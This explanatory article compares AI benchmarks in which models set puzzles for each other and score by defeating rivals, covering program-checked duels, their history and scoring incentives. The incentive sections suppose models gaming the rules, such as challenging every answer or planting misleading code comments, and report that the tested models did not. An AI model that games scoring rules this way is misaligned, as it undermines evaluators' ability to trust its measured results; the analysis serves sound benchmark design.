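# Benchmarks in which AI systems score by beating one another instead of satisfying a judge

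## What does it mean to take the judge out of a benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard test that gives several AI models the same tasks and compares their scores. Most benchmarks follow a pattern that *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces to a dataset, an answer key and grading. People write the questions, fix the correct answers in advance and mark each model against them. Where a task has no single correct answer, such as writing a letter, a person or another model judges the output. A competitive benchmark takes its scores from contests between the models themselves. One model sets a problem, attacks a program or makes a move, and it gains when another model fails.

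### One task, three scores

For example, a small task might be to find a whole number that gives 30 when added to its own cube. The answer is 3, since 27 + 3 = 30.

With an answer key, the test writer records the correct answer to a question, say 3, before any model sees the question. A model that answers 3 gets the mark. If the test writer records 4 by mistake, a model that answers 4 gets the mark instead, and the grading alone will not expose the error.

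An external judge is a person or model outside the contest whose opinion of an output decides its score. A sum doesn't need such a judge, but a judge can give credit for clear working or prefer one of two correct explanations. However, judges' opinions vary. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) cites a case from research on computer-made images where one specialist could spot nearly every fake, while the same fakes fooled many paid online raters. Models used as judges have their own biases.

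In a contest, one model, the proposer, writes a task, such as finding a whole number that gives 30 when added to its own cube, and submits its own solution, 3. A checker, a program that decides mechanically whether an answer meets a stated condition, confirms that 3 cubed plus 3 is 30. This makes the problem valid, meaning that it is well defined and its proposer has supplied a correct solution. If the proposer had asked for 31, the problem would fail this check because no whole number works. Another model, the solver, receives a valid task without the solution. If the solver answers 4, the checker computes 68 and the proposer scores a point. If it answers 3, the proposer gains nothing. A duel is a match of several such rounds in which the two models alternate roles. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss, which is true here if the solver loses a point whenever the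 proposer scores one.

A benchmark can pit models against each other and still rely on a judge. On Chatbot Arena, two models answer the same prompt and a person votes for the better reply, so every win or loss is a human opinion. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) contrasts this with its own duels, which are checked by a program.

Behind any of these scores lie four decisions:

- Choosing the task. Somebody has to settle what the models will face, and so which skill the test measures.
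- Ruling it fair. A task may be ambiguous, impossible or outside the agreed subject.
- Ruling the answer right. This is the work people usually have in mind when they speak of a judge.
- Weighing the results. A hard problem may deserve more credit than an easy one, and a win over a strong opponent more than a win over a weak one.

For the cube problem, the decisions fall as follows.

| Decision | Answer key | External judge | Contest with a checker |
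|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Author of the test | Author of the test, or a user | Proposer |
| Ruling it fair | Author of the test | Author of the test, or the judge | Checker, by testing the proposer's solution |
| Ruling the answer right | The list, fixed in advance | Judge | Checker |
| Weighing the results | Author of the test | Judge's marks, combined by the organiser's rule | Organiser's scoring rule |

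Even in the last column, a person has written the checker, told the proposer what sort of problem it may set and chosen how many points to deduct for a failure. These are still judgements, but they come before the match and apply to every competitor alike, which is an improvement on case-by-case opinion. The cube problem is also a favourable example for the contest, because arithmetic settles it. No comparable program can tell whether a proof is complete or an essay persuasive, so contests on those tasks need some other way to rule on answers.

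### How fixed tests wear out

A test reaches saturation when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE, a collection of language tasks, saturated within a year, although its makers had described solving it as beyond the methods of the day. In mathematics, Marro and colleagues count roughly three years before a model passed 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. By 2025 some tests were saturated on release, such as that year's AIME, an American school competition on which the model Grok-3 immediately scored 93.3%.

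Contamination, a separate fault, occurs when a model has seen test material during training, so that a correct answer may come from memory. Henniger and Poesia point to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions publicly available online, and add that outsiders who cannot inspect the training data cannot tell memory from reasoning. A test can mislead even when its answers stay secret, because if a field spends years choosing methods by their scores on one dataset, the methods come to fit that dataset's quirks.

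The obvious remedy is to write harder questions, but this is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions. Marro and colleagues expect money to stop helping at some point, because people may become unable to write questions that challenge the best models, confirm the reference answers, assess whole solutions or tell a hard question from a muddled one. These tasks make up most of a judge's work. A contest in which the models write the problems could provide a fresh supply that gets harder as the competitors improve, but only if the models can write good problems.

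### The duel of 1535

Several recent designers model their benchmarks on the public disputes of Renaissance Italy. Scholars made careers by winning these disputes, as Azzolini shows in *There were no medals to be won* (2019). A mathematician would send a rival a list of problems with a time limit, and the rival would send a list back. Losing could badly damage a mathematician's career. The winner might gain paying pupils, a university chair or a higher salary, according to *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice*, History News Network's excerpt from Fabio Toscano's book *The Secret Formula*.

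Early in 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of commercial arithmetic in Venice. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other. On 22 February they deposited the lists with a notary, Iacomo Zambelli, and agreed to hand over their solutions forty or fifty days later. Whoever solved more would win, and each man would buy a dinner at the tavern for every problem he failed to solve. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

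Tartaglia explained his speed in a conversation translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. All of Fior's problems came down to one type of equation, x³ + px = q in modern notation. One concerned a tree twelve braccia (arm's lengths) high, which had snapped so that the standing part was the cube root of the fallen part, which gives x³ + x = 12. In another, a man sold a sapphire for 500 ducats at a profit equal to the cube root of what he had paid for it, so x³ + x = 500. According to a well-known treatise, no general rule for such equations could exist. Fior had presumably learnt a rule from his teacher Scipione dal Ferro, who had discovered it years earlier and chosen not to publish it. Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February, as Katscher recounts in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* (2011). Accounts differ on whether he found it before the two men exchanged their lists of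 problems or during the contest.

Thirty correct answers to Fior's list therefore amounted to one success repeated thirty times. According to a report that Tartaglia confirmed, the two men had agreed that every problem would be of a different kind. Fior's list hardly met that condition, but Tartaglia had little reason to complain because he could solve every problem on it. Tartaglia's own list covered different kinds of problem, so Fior's score of zero is more informative than Tartaglia's thirty.

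Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) retell this story in *MathDuels* as the pattern for their benchmark, and Henniger and Poesia do the same for theirs. The story appeals to Henniger and Poesia because spectators could confirm a win without following the reasoning behind it, and because a stronger mathematician could always arrive with harder problems.

The duel still needed outsiders. The notary kept both lists under seal so that neither man could rewrite his questions after seeing his rival's, which required honesty but no mathematics. Anyone could check an answer to one of Fior's problems using only arithmetic, by cubing the proposed number and adding. If the contestants disagreed about a problem or a solution, custom required a public debate before judges, notaries, government officials and a crowd. Xu and colleagues cite that custom as the precedent for their verifier model, which is used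 only to settle whether a problem is sound or which disputed answer is right.

Fairness depended mostly on honour. A gentlemen's agreement forbade a contestant to set problems he could not solve himself, and at least one man, Zuanne da Coi, had already broken it in an earlier challenge to Tartaglia. The same complaint came up again in Tartaglia's quarrel with Lodovico Ferrari, which led to a public debate in Milan in 1548 with the governor as referee. Arithmetic could not settle Tartaglia's objections that one of Ferrari's problems was no question for a mathematician and that Ferrari had posed another in public without knowing a general rule for it.

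### From corrupted sentences to human attackers

In machine learning, the idea came up well before models could write problems worth solving. In *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, Smith (2012) objected to scoring language software by its agreement with human annotators. Smith argued that a high score showed only that a program had reproduced what particular people, with particular training, had written down in the time they had. Smith proposed a game instead. One performer, Zellig, takes a real sentence and produces a corrupted version. A second performer, Claude (named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, years before Anthropic's models), sees the two in random order and must pick out the fake. The score S is the share of rounds in which Claude picks correctly.

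Nobody has to judge the answers, because the organiser knows which sentence came from the original text. Smith says that the two performers, Claude and Zellig, are not in direct competition, so the game is not zero-sum between them. Claudes facing the same Zellig compete for the highest S, and Zelligs facing the same Claude compete for the lowest. Another performer, John, selects the texts, so the game also tests the choice of material.

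The weak point is that a Zellig can win unfairly. If it swaps one common word for another of the same kind, the result may be a perfectly good sentence, and then no Claude can do better than a coin toss. S falls to 50%, which makes that Zellig look excellent. Smith saw this problem and asked for Zelligs that stump the Claudes of the day to differing degrees. That standard is sensible, but S does not enforce it. The paper reports no experiment and leaves cheating and collusion as open questions.

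Five years later a workshop ran a similar contest with people on both sides. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the contest, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, which borrowed its format from a secure-programming competition. Builders supplied programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers took a sentence from a review and altered it slightly to make a pair. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that the word "mad" would lead a program to label the sentence negative. A pair broke a program if the program labelled one sentence correctly and the other wrongly. A breaker's score against each program was the share of pairs that broke it multiplied by the program's accuracy on ordinary reviews, so breaking a more accurate program earned more points.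 The breaker's final score was the average over all the programs.

The Utrecht team came first with 31.17, followed by Ohio State University with 28.66. Two teams that generated their sentences largely by machine scored 19.28 and 7.48. This suggests that machine-generated attacks were still weak in 2017, though four teams are thin evidence. Among the builders, the winner depended on the scoring rule. A deliberately naive baseline program had the highest F1, a standard accuracy measure, while a different program had the fewest broken pairs. A pair did not count as broken if the program got both sentences wrong, so a program that failed consistently could look robust.

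The organisers had left two of a judge's jobs to the breakers, who supplied the correct labels for their own sentences and decided whether each pair was permissible. On review, the organisers found some of the labels questionable, and in some pairs the breaker had changed far more than the rules intended. For future contests they recommended outside checks on the labels, perhaps only those a contestant disputed, and outside review of whether each pair was permissible.

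Olsson and colleagues removed people from the individual matches. They worked with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The two normally train as a pair, but Olsson and colleagues entered many of each in a tournament. In each match, a discriminator examined one batch of fake images and one batch of real ones, and each mistake counted as a win for the generator. Without the real images, a discriminator could have reached the top rating by calling everything fake. As in Smith's game, the organiser knows the right answers, here because it knows where each image came from.

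In a tournament between twenty saved stages of a single training run, the ratings tracked the generator's progress about as well as an established measure did. For hand-drawn apples, the established measure was a poor fit and gave its best score to the untrained generator, while the tournament ratings kept rising as the drawings improved. The researchers judged that improvement by eye, so human opinion was still the standard for testing the method. The ratings also have meaning only within the pool of models that compete and are ranked together. And since each game used single images, a generator that produced one convincing picture repeatedly could do well.

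Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, put people back in the attacking role. A person writes an example meant to fool a current model, and other people check that the example is sound and that the model got it wrong. For questions about a passage, a program compares the model's answer with the attacker's and counts the model as fooled if the two share too few words. Researchers then train new models on the collected examples and start another round against them, so the test changes as the models improve. One of the founding datasets exposed weaknesses that fixed tests had missed. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on the dataset's second and third rounds.

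Human attackers soon found it harder to make the models err. In the later rounds of that dataset, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error, and in a related project each valid example took longer to produce as the target model got stronger. Kiela and colleagues hoped that expert linguists would do better than paid online workers. In the 2026 duels, models do the attacking instead of people.

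## How can two models test each other when a program checks the answers?

In The Token Games, the benchmark that Henniger and Poesia built, a program rules on every answer. The proposer writes its problem as a function in the programming language Python. The function takes an input, tests it and returns either true or false, and any input that makes it return true is a solution. The cube problem, for example, would look like this:

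```
def mystery(x):
    return x**3 + x == 30
```

Here `x**3` means x cubed, so the function returns true for 3 and false for 4. The function is both the problem statement and the answer checker, so nobody has to interpret the question or keep a separate answer key.

### Problems in the form of programs

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this format and published 397 problems in it. One of the easiest asks for a piece of text that gives "Hello world" when reversed and joined to "world". Another is the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver must list the moves that carry eight discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One of the hardest asks for a factor of a 60-digit number, which takes advanced methods to find but can be checked with a single division.

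The format is useful for a contest because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so the checker can be far less capable than the competitors. Programming puzzles can express any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and even some unsolved problems in mathematics. A puzzle may have several correct answers, and the checker accepts all of them.

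The checker needs a time limit because some functions never finish. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a puzzle whose answer is a program that outputs its own source code. To check an answer, the checker has to run whatever code the solver submits, and that code may loop forever.

Some problems need rewording before a program can check the answers. It's hard to write a function that quickly confirms a route is the shortest possible, so the puzzle sets a maximum length and asks for a route within it. Whoever writes the puzzle must first solve the original problem to find a sensible maximum. A question about how many numbers have some property can become a request to list them all.

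Other tasks do not fit the puzzle format at all. Schuster and colleagues exclude tasks that require common sense, knowledge of names and dates, image recognition or a conversation. They also exclude questions that are difficult because they require knowing the theory, such as the probability of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice. Skill at any of these tasks does not help a model in a contest built on programming puzzles.

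A small user study gives some evidence that the puzzles measure programming skill. Experienced programmers solved 87% of the puzzles they attempted, and beginners solved 76%. OpenAI's Codex, the best model of 2021, solved up to 18% of the full set with one try at each puzzle.

People wrote those puzzles or adapted them from competitions and textbooks. *ACES* (2023) had a language model write new ones, each with a solution that made the function return true. Its prompts listed the skills a puzzle should involve and asked for a difficulty score of at least 90 out of 100. Researchers have mostly used model-written problems as training data, because a faulty problem does less harm there than in a test. The Token Games uses them for testing, so it needs a way to reject the faulty ones.

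### A round, step by step

Each round of a duel goes as follows.

1. The proposer works in a private scratchpad, then submits a puzzle and a sample solution.
2. The checker runs the puzzle on the sample solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. If the function returns false, crashes or runs out of time, the puzzle is invalid. The solver gets a point and the round ends there.
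3. If the puzzle is valid, the solver receives its code, without the sample solution or the proposer's reasoning.
4. The solver submits an answer, which need not match the sample solution, and the checker runs the puzzle on it.
5. If the answer fails, the proposer gets a point. If it works, the round is a draw and neither model scores.

The models then swap roles. After a fixed number of rounds, the model with more points wins the duel, and equal scores make it a draw.

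The proposer's instructions tell it to make the puzzle as hard as it can and warn that it will lose out if its sample solution is wrong. They also include the puzzles from earlier rounds, so that the proposer can judge how difficult the next one should be. A model sees the code for its opponent's puzzles, its own answers and the results, but never the opponent's explanations. The solver's much shorter instructions contain only the current puzzle and the answer format.

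The published description is inconsistent about whether the history includes invalid puzzles. According to the text, the history covers all previous rounds, but the printed algorithm skips the history update whenever a puzzle is invalid. This matters because a proposer that cannot see its failed puzzles has less reason to try something easier.

The instructions also forbid the proposer from repeating an earlier puzzle, but the algorithm doesn't check for this. A puzzle is valid if its sample solution works, so Fior's thirty versions of one equation would all have passed.

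### Some rounds from the duels

Henniger and Poesia ran a tournament with ten models and then a larger one with 18. The rounds below come from both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 set Grok 4 an easy puzzle. Computers store each character as a number, and the puzzle asked for an input whose character numbers add up to a perfect square. The sample solution was the letter "d", whose number is 100, or 10 squared. Grok 4 answered with the digit 1, whose number is 49, or 7 squared. Both answers are correct, so neither model scored. Grok 4 would have been marked wrong if the answer key had listed only "d".

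Claude Opus 4.5 did better against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a puzzle about an eight-digit number. The number had to meet these conditions:

- its digits add up to 36;
- it is divisible by 9 and by 11;
- its first and last digits are the same;
- it contains exactly two zeros;
- its fourth and fifth digits multiply to 35;
- when each digit is multiplied by its position and the eight products are combined by XOR, the result is 52.

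XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever they differ. The sample solution, 50075685, meets every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 40757904, which meets all of them except the last, where the result is 48 instead of 52. The checker gives no partial credit, so the proposer got the point. A human marker might have given the answer most of the credit.

In one round of the larger tournament, the solver failed to factorise a Mersenne number, a number one less than a power of two. A small example is 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89. Larger Mersenne numbers can be very hard to factorise, but multiplying the factors back together is easy, so such a puzzle suits a proposer that already knows the factors.

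Proposers in The Token Games often fail to solve their own puzzles. One based a puzzle on a miniature version of RSA, a widely used encryption system. The task was to find a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117. The proposer gave 123,456 as its sample solution, but the fifth power of that number leaves a remainder of 995,348. The checker rejected the puzzle, and the solver got a point without attempting it. The puzzle did have a solution, 394,033, so a puzzle can be ruled invalid just because its proposer could not solve it.

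Grok 4.20 set an impossible puzzle by asking for a number x that equals zero and for which 1 divided by x is negative. Its sample solution was "minus zero", a value in the international standard for computer arithmetic, under which 1 divided by minus zero is minus infinity. However, Python treats any division by zero as an error, so no input could make the puzzle's function return true. The validity test kept the puzzle from reaching the solver, DeepSeek V3.2.

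The checker can also reject an answer that any person would accept. In one round, the sample solution was a quine, which is code that reproduces its own text. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same expression but wrote it with stray backticks, the marks used to set off code in prose. The checker treated the backticks as part of the answer, so the model lost the round. It had solved the puzzle, so the loss measures how well it followed the answer format.

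### The fate of 12,852 puzzles

The larger tournament covered all 306 ordered pairings of 18 models, so each pair met in both orders and each model had a turn at proposing first. Henniger and Poesia ran each ordered pairing three times, for a total of 918 duels. Each duel had 14 rounds, seven with each model as proposer, and each model proposed 714 puzzles over the tournament. Most models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The exceptions were low-effort versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the older GPT-4o, which served as a baseline without extended reasoning.

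| What happened to the puzzle | Who scored | Share of puzzles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample solution failed | Solver | 28.2% | 3,600 |
| The opponent solved it | Nobody | 55.6% | 7,100 |
| The opponent failed to solve it | Proposer | 16% | 2,100 |

An average duel therefore had about four invalid puzzles, eight that the opponent solved and two that it did not. Almost two thirds of all points came from proposers' mistakes. Solvers get these points without solving anything, so a model's points total is a weaker measure of its problem-solving than it may seem. Henniger and Poesia also report the share of valid puzzles that each model solved, which excludes these points.

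On that measure many of the models are close together, with nine of the 18 solving between 85% and 99% of the valid puzzles they faced. The same nine differed far more as proposers. GPT-5.4 stumped its opponent with 60.4% of its puzzles, the highest rate, while the low-effort version of GPT-5.5 did so with 9.5%. GPT-4o succeeded with only one of its 714 puzzles. The contest separates the stronger models mostly by the puzzles they set. If it counted only solving, it would already be near saturation for them.

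Models fail as proposers in different ways. In the ten-model tournament, where each model proposed 90 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its default setting gave a wrong sample solution for 88 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for only 11, but its opponents solved 67 of its puzzles, which suggests that its puzzles were too easy. The best proposer, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 13 invalid puzzles and 39 that its opponents could not solve.

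Some proposers made their own puzzles easier to solve. GPT-5 Mini often added comments that explained its code, and sometimes included the expected answer, even though the solver could read them. Stronger models wrote less helpful comments. Henniger and Poesia found none that used comments or names to mislead an opponent, although the rules allowed it.

### Do the puzzles get harder during a duel?

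A proposer that sees its opponent solve every puzzle has a reason to try something harder. Duel results alone cannot show whether it does, because a puzzle may go unsolved either because it is hard or because the opponent is weak. Henniger and Poesia therefore collected the puzzles after the duels and gave them to the same few models. In the larger tournament, they used three models and found that the puzzles got harder as the duels went on.

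In the ten-model tournament, GPT-5 Mini was given every valid puzzle and solved 86.8% of those from the first turn and 77.4% of those from the tenth. Its success rate fell by about one percentage point per turn, and GPT-5.2's fell by about two and a half. Invalid puzzles cannot explain the fall because these figures exclude them.

The change made little difference to the original opponents, which failed on 19% of the valid puzzles in the first five turns and 22% in the last five. Proposers, however, gave more wrong sample solutions. The share of invalid puzzles rose from 24.4% in the first turn to 41.1% in the tenth, which Henniger and Poesia take as a sign of growing ambition. But most of that increase came by the second turn, when the share had already reached 40%. It then fluctuated, peaking at 52.2% in the fourth turn.

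It is also unclear how much of the rise in difficulty comes from the proposer adapting to its opponent. The instructions forbid repetition, so a proposer that follows them has to move on from its first ideas, which may have been its easiest.

### What the models chose to ask

Henniger and Poesia counted 3,607 distinct topics across the larger tournament and found that proposers differed in which topics they used most often. The count depends on how finely the topics are divided, and many puzzles share a basic structure. In the ten-model tournament, most puzzles were lists of conditions on a number or a piece of text, like the eight-digit puzzle above. Common conditions involved remainders after division, prime numbers, palindromes and checksums. Harder puzzles usually had more conditions. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 with a puzzle that had 13 conditions and the sample solution "K3ySt0n3_42!".

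A few puzzles involved much more than lists. One from Gemini 3.1 Pro required a Brainfuck program of at most 50 characters that would print the letter Z a thousand times. Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward programming language with only eight commands. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the puzzle with one loop inside another. A puzzle from GLM-5.2 defined a small computer with its own instructions and required the opponent to write 16 bytes of code for it.

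Gemini 3 Flash's puzzle relied on a quirk of Python. Python assigns every whole number another number, called its hash. A small number's hash is normally the number itself, but the hash of −1 is −2 because the standard version of Python reserves −1 to signal an error. The puzzle was to find a negative whole number whose hash is twice the number, so the only answer is −1. Gemini 3.1 Pro found it. This puzzle mostly tests knowledge of Python's inner workings, although Henniger and Poesia say that programming puzzles can be very hard while needing only a basic ability to read code. Puzzles built on ciphers and cryptographic hashes raise a similar doubt about what a win measures.

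These subjects came from the competing models, not from an organiser. Each model faced whatever mix its rivals produced, so its test would have been different with other rivals.

### What the designers still decide

As with the cube problem, the program checks whether a puzzle is fair and whether an answer is right, and anyone with the code can rerun the check. The proposers choose the tasks, but only within limits that people set.

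The format is the strictest of those limits because it excludes every task that a short program cannot check. The prompts' instruction to proposers to aim for difficulty also matters, and asking for elegant or instructive puzzles might well have produced a different contest. Even the choice of Python affected results, since the minus-zero puzzle's sample solution would have worked in a language that follows the arithmetic standard more closely.

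The designers also set the time limit for each check, and a correct answer that takes too long to confirm counts as wrong. They wrote the rule for reading answers, under which Claude Opus 4.8 lost credit for its quine. They set each duel at 14 rounds, but only about six produce a point on average, so one misread answer can change who wins.

The Token Games gives one point for a puzzle that defeats the opponent, however hard the puzzle is. The opponent gets one point if the puzzle's sample solution fails. Schuster and colleagues had earlier suggested that harder puzzles could be worth more, so that factorising a famous large number would count for more than reversing a word.

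## What behaviour do the scoring rules reward?

The points on offer in The Token Games determine how much risk a proposer should take when it sets a puzzle.

### When a hard puzzle is worth the risk

Let v be the probability that the proposer's own solution works. Let s be the probability that the opponent solves the puzzle, given that it is valid. A round can end in three ways:

- The proposer's solution fails, with probability 1 − v, and the opponent gains a point.
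- The proposer's solution works and the opponent fails, with probability v(1 − s), and the proposer gains a point.
- Both solutions work, with probability v × s, and nobody scores.

The proposer's expected margin, meaning its average lead over the opponent from one such round, is therefore

v(1 − s) − (1 − v).

If v is 0.8 and s is 0.5, for example, the margin is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, or one point every five rounds.

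With a trivial puzzle, v and s are both 1, so the margin is 0. A hard puzzle has a better margin only when v is greater than 1/(2 − s).

| Chance that the opponent solves a valid puzzle (s) | The proposer's solution must work more often than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 91% |

A puzzle is worth setting only if the proposer gets its own solution right more than half the time, even if no opponent could solve it. Against a strong solver, the proposer has to be right almost always.

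The counts that Henniger and Poesia published for the larger tournament show which models met this standard.

| Proposer | Valid puzzles (v) | Valid puzzles that opponents solved (s) | Threshold for v | Margin per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 36% | 61% | +0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 70% | 77% | +0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97% | 98% | 98% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 76% | 81% | −0.40 |
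| GPT-5.5, low effort | 34% | 72% | 78% | −0.57 |

Ten of the 18 models had a negative margin. Each would have done better as a proposer by setting only trivial puzzles.

The instructions may be partly to blame. They ask for the hardest possible puzzle but don't give the size of the penalty for a wrong sample solution, so a model cannot work out the threshold. A model that takes them literally will attempt puzzles that are too hard for it, so a low score may result from following the instructions as well as from poor judgement.

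The formula also gives every point the same value, whereas the ratings depend only on who wins each duel. In the last round, a proposer that is one point behind should risk its hardest puzzle, because losing a second point would not change the result, and a proposer that is one point ahead should set a trivial one. Such endgame play is difficult because the printed instructions do not give the number of rounds in a duel.

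### A weak solver that outranks a strong one

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it faced, which put it 15th of the 18 models. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89.3% and came fifth. Yet Haiku's overall rating is 1000, the fixed reference point of the scale, and GPT-5.5's is 739. That gap implies Haiku would win about four in five of their duels.

The explanation is in the points each model won and lost over its 102 duels. Each model was due to face 714 puzzles but received only the valid ones, so the figures for opponents' invalid puzzles can be calculated from the published counts.

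| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Won by defeating the opponent | 13 | 68 |
| Won from opponents' invalid puzzles | 176 | 219 |
| Lost through its own invalid puzzles | 23 | 474 |
| Lost by failing to solve valid puzzles | 164 | 53 |
| Net | +2 | −240 |

GPT-5.5 won 98 more points than Haiku but lost 340 more. Its net loss was more than two points per duel, when an average duel produces only about six. Haiku's lead comes entirely from the penalty for invalid puzzles, because without it Haiku would have finished at −151 and GPT-5.5 at +15, had both models still played as they did.

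Proposers also made more mistakes against GPT-5.5. If they had failed equally often against every opponent, Haiku would have received about 212 invalid puzzles and GPT-5.5 about 185. Instead, Haiku received 176 and GPT-5.5 received 219. Perhaps proposers attempted more difficult puzzles after GPT-5.5 solved their early ones, and got them wrong. If so, they took extra risks against the kind of opponent where those risks are least worthwhile.

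Henniger and Poesia argue that a duel tests whether a model can assess its own abilities, because a model should not set puzzles it cannot solve. The penalty does reward this, but it also rewards other things, such as checking one's work. GPT-5.5 set 474 invalid puzzles at low effort and 69 at its highest effort setting, while its success rate as a solver rose only from 89.3% to 97.6%. Many of the invalid puzzles at low effort may therefore have come from failing to check its work.

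Some puzzles were invalid because of small errors in carrying out sound ideas. GPT-5.5 based one on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics used in encryption, but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant it reproduced from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the theory behind a challenge Fermat set in 1657, but made a mistake multiplying large numbers. Each model lost a point, the same penalty as for a puzzle based on a complete misunderstanding.

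Haiku's record is weak evidence that it knows its own limits. Its opponents solved 678 of its 691 valid puzzles, so a model that always wrote easy puzzles without knowing its limits would have had much the same results. GPT-5.4's record is stronger evidence, with 431 puzzles that the opponent failed to solve and only 44 invalid ones. But a valid puzzle shows only that the proposer supplied a working answer. When GPT-5.4 later tried its own valid puzzles without its notes, it failed to solve 17% of them.

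### Three ways to treat a bad question

Other contests have more lenient rules for a proposer's mistakes. In MathDuels, the model Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. The question is clear and the answer is 98. Kimi K2.5 gave 199, but most of the other models answered correctly.

Kimi K2.5 would have lost a point in The Token Games, and no other model would have attempted the problem. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, Marro and colleagues' contest in which models criticise one another's answers, would have dropped the question once a critic exposed the wrong answer. MathDuels kept the question, replaced the answer 199 with 98 and limited the credit Kimi K2.5 could earn from it.

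| Contest | Valid but easy question | Sound question, wrong answer from the proposer | Ill-posed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | No change | Opponent gains a point | Opponent gains a point |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | Lowers the proposer's rating for setting questions | Dropped, and the proposer can try again | Dropped, and the proposer can try again |
| MathDuels | Lowers the proposer's rating for setting questions | Kept, with limited credit | Dropped |

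The Token Games penalises failed questions but not easy ones. The other two contests do roughly the opposite. Both rate a proposer by the difficulty of the questions that aren't dropped, so an easy question lowers the rating while a dropped one doesn't affect it. The best strategy for this rating alone is to always attempt hard questions.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking gives models the most room to risk hard questions, because it allows up to five attempts at a valid question on each topic. Suppose a model gets only three in ten of its hard questions right. It would lose heavily in The Token Games, but in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking its chance of at least one valid question in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the attempts are independent.

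Marro and colleagues have good reason to drop ill-posed questions, which have no meaningful difficulty and would distort everyone's ratings if counted. But the ratings then don't directly measure how reliably a model writes valid questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a valid question on only eight of 44 topics, and its rating as a question-setter is based on those eight. The four strongest models produced one on all 44, although some of those questions may have taken several attempts. Marro and colleagues publish the failure rates separately, so a reader who cares about reliability has to look at them alongside the ratings.

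Proposers are also warned that a question with a wrong answer will not be used. In a smaller experiment without that warning, the ranking of solvers changed only slightly. The paper does not report whether proposers became more careless, which would be the more useful result here.

MathDuels removes a problem from all the ratings if its verifier model finds the problem ill-posed. If the problem is sound but the proposer's answer is wrong, the problem still counts towards the proposer's rating, at the lower of its measured difficulty and the average difficulty of the proposer's correctly answered problems. Xu and colleagues added this cap so that a model could not raise its rating with hard problems it had answered wrongly.

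Suppose a proposer has 29 correctly answered problems with an average difficulty of 1400. It then sets one of difficulty 1900 and gets the answer wrong. The cap reduces the new problem's difficulty to 1400, so the average stays at 1400. Without the cap, the average would have risen to about 1417. If the new problem's difficulty had been 1100, the cap would not have applied and the average would have fallen to 1390.

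A proposer that gives a wrong answer to a hard problem therefore loses only the credit it might have earned. Oddly, under the same rule, the proposer in this example would have done better if its easy problem had been ill-posed. In practice, the verifier model removed only 11 of 570 problems, so ill-posed problems could not have affected the published ratings much.

### What an accusation costs

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the proposer also reviews the solver's answer and either accepts it or claims that it contains an error. Other models, and people if necessary, then rule on the claim.

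| Proposer's choice | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | None needed | Solver wins |
| Alleges an error | Claim rejected | Solver wins |
| Alleges an error | Nobody can settle it | Round dropped |
| Alleges an error | Claim upheld | Proposer wins |

Accepting an answer is never better for the proposer than challenging it. If the challenge is wrong, the proposer scores the same as if it had accepted the answer. If the challenge is too unclear to settle, the proposer avoids a loss. A proposer trying only to maximize its score should therefore challenge every answer.

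The rules also favour critiques with several claims. If one claim identifies a real error and another is mistaken, the judges uphold the whole critique. A critic that is unsure where the error lies can therefore list several possibilities. Judges may reject a critique for containing too many claims, but Marro and colleagues saw no case that warranted this.

The models did not exploit any of this. They accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers and challenged the other 618. The final results imply that only about 25 challenges, or 4%, failed. However, the instructions describe the critic's task as checking an answer and do not mention that a successful challenge wins the round. Each model also reviews its own critique for accuracy before submitting it. The low rate of false accusations therefore shows how models behave when asked to be accurate, and a model trained to win might behave differently.

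A penalty for rejected claims would remove the incentive. If an upheld claim earned one point and a rejected claim lost one, a critic would gain on average only from claims with more than a 50% chance of being upheld. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the break-even chance would be 20%.

The contest doesn't rate critics separately because, when an answer survives, the result doesn't show whether the question was easy or the critic missed an error. Marro and colleagues therefore use one rating for both setting questions and finding errors. The scoring could still penalise false accusations, because the judges' rulings identify them directly.

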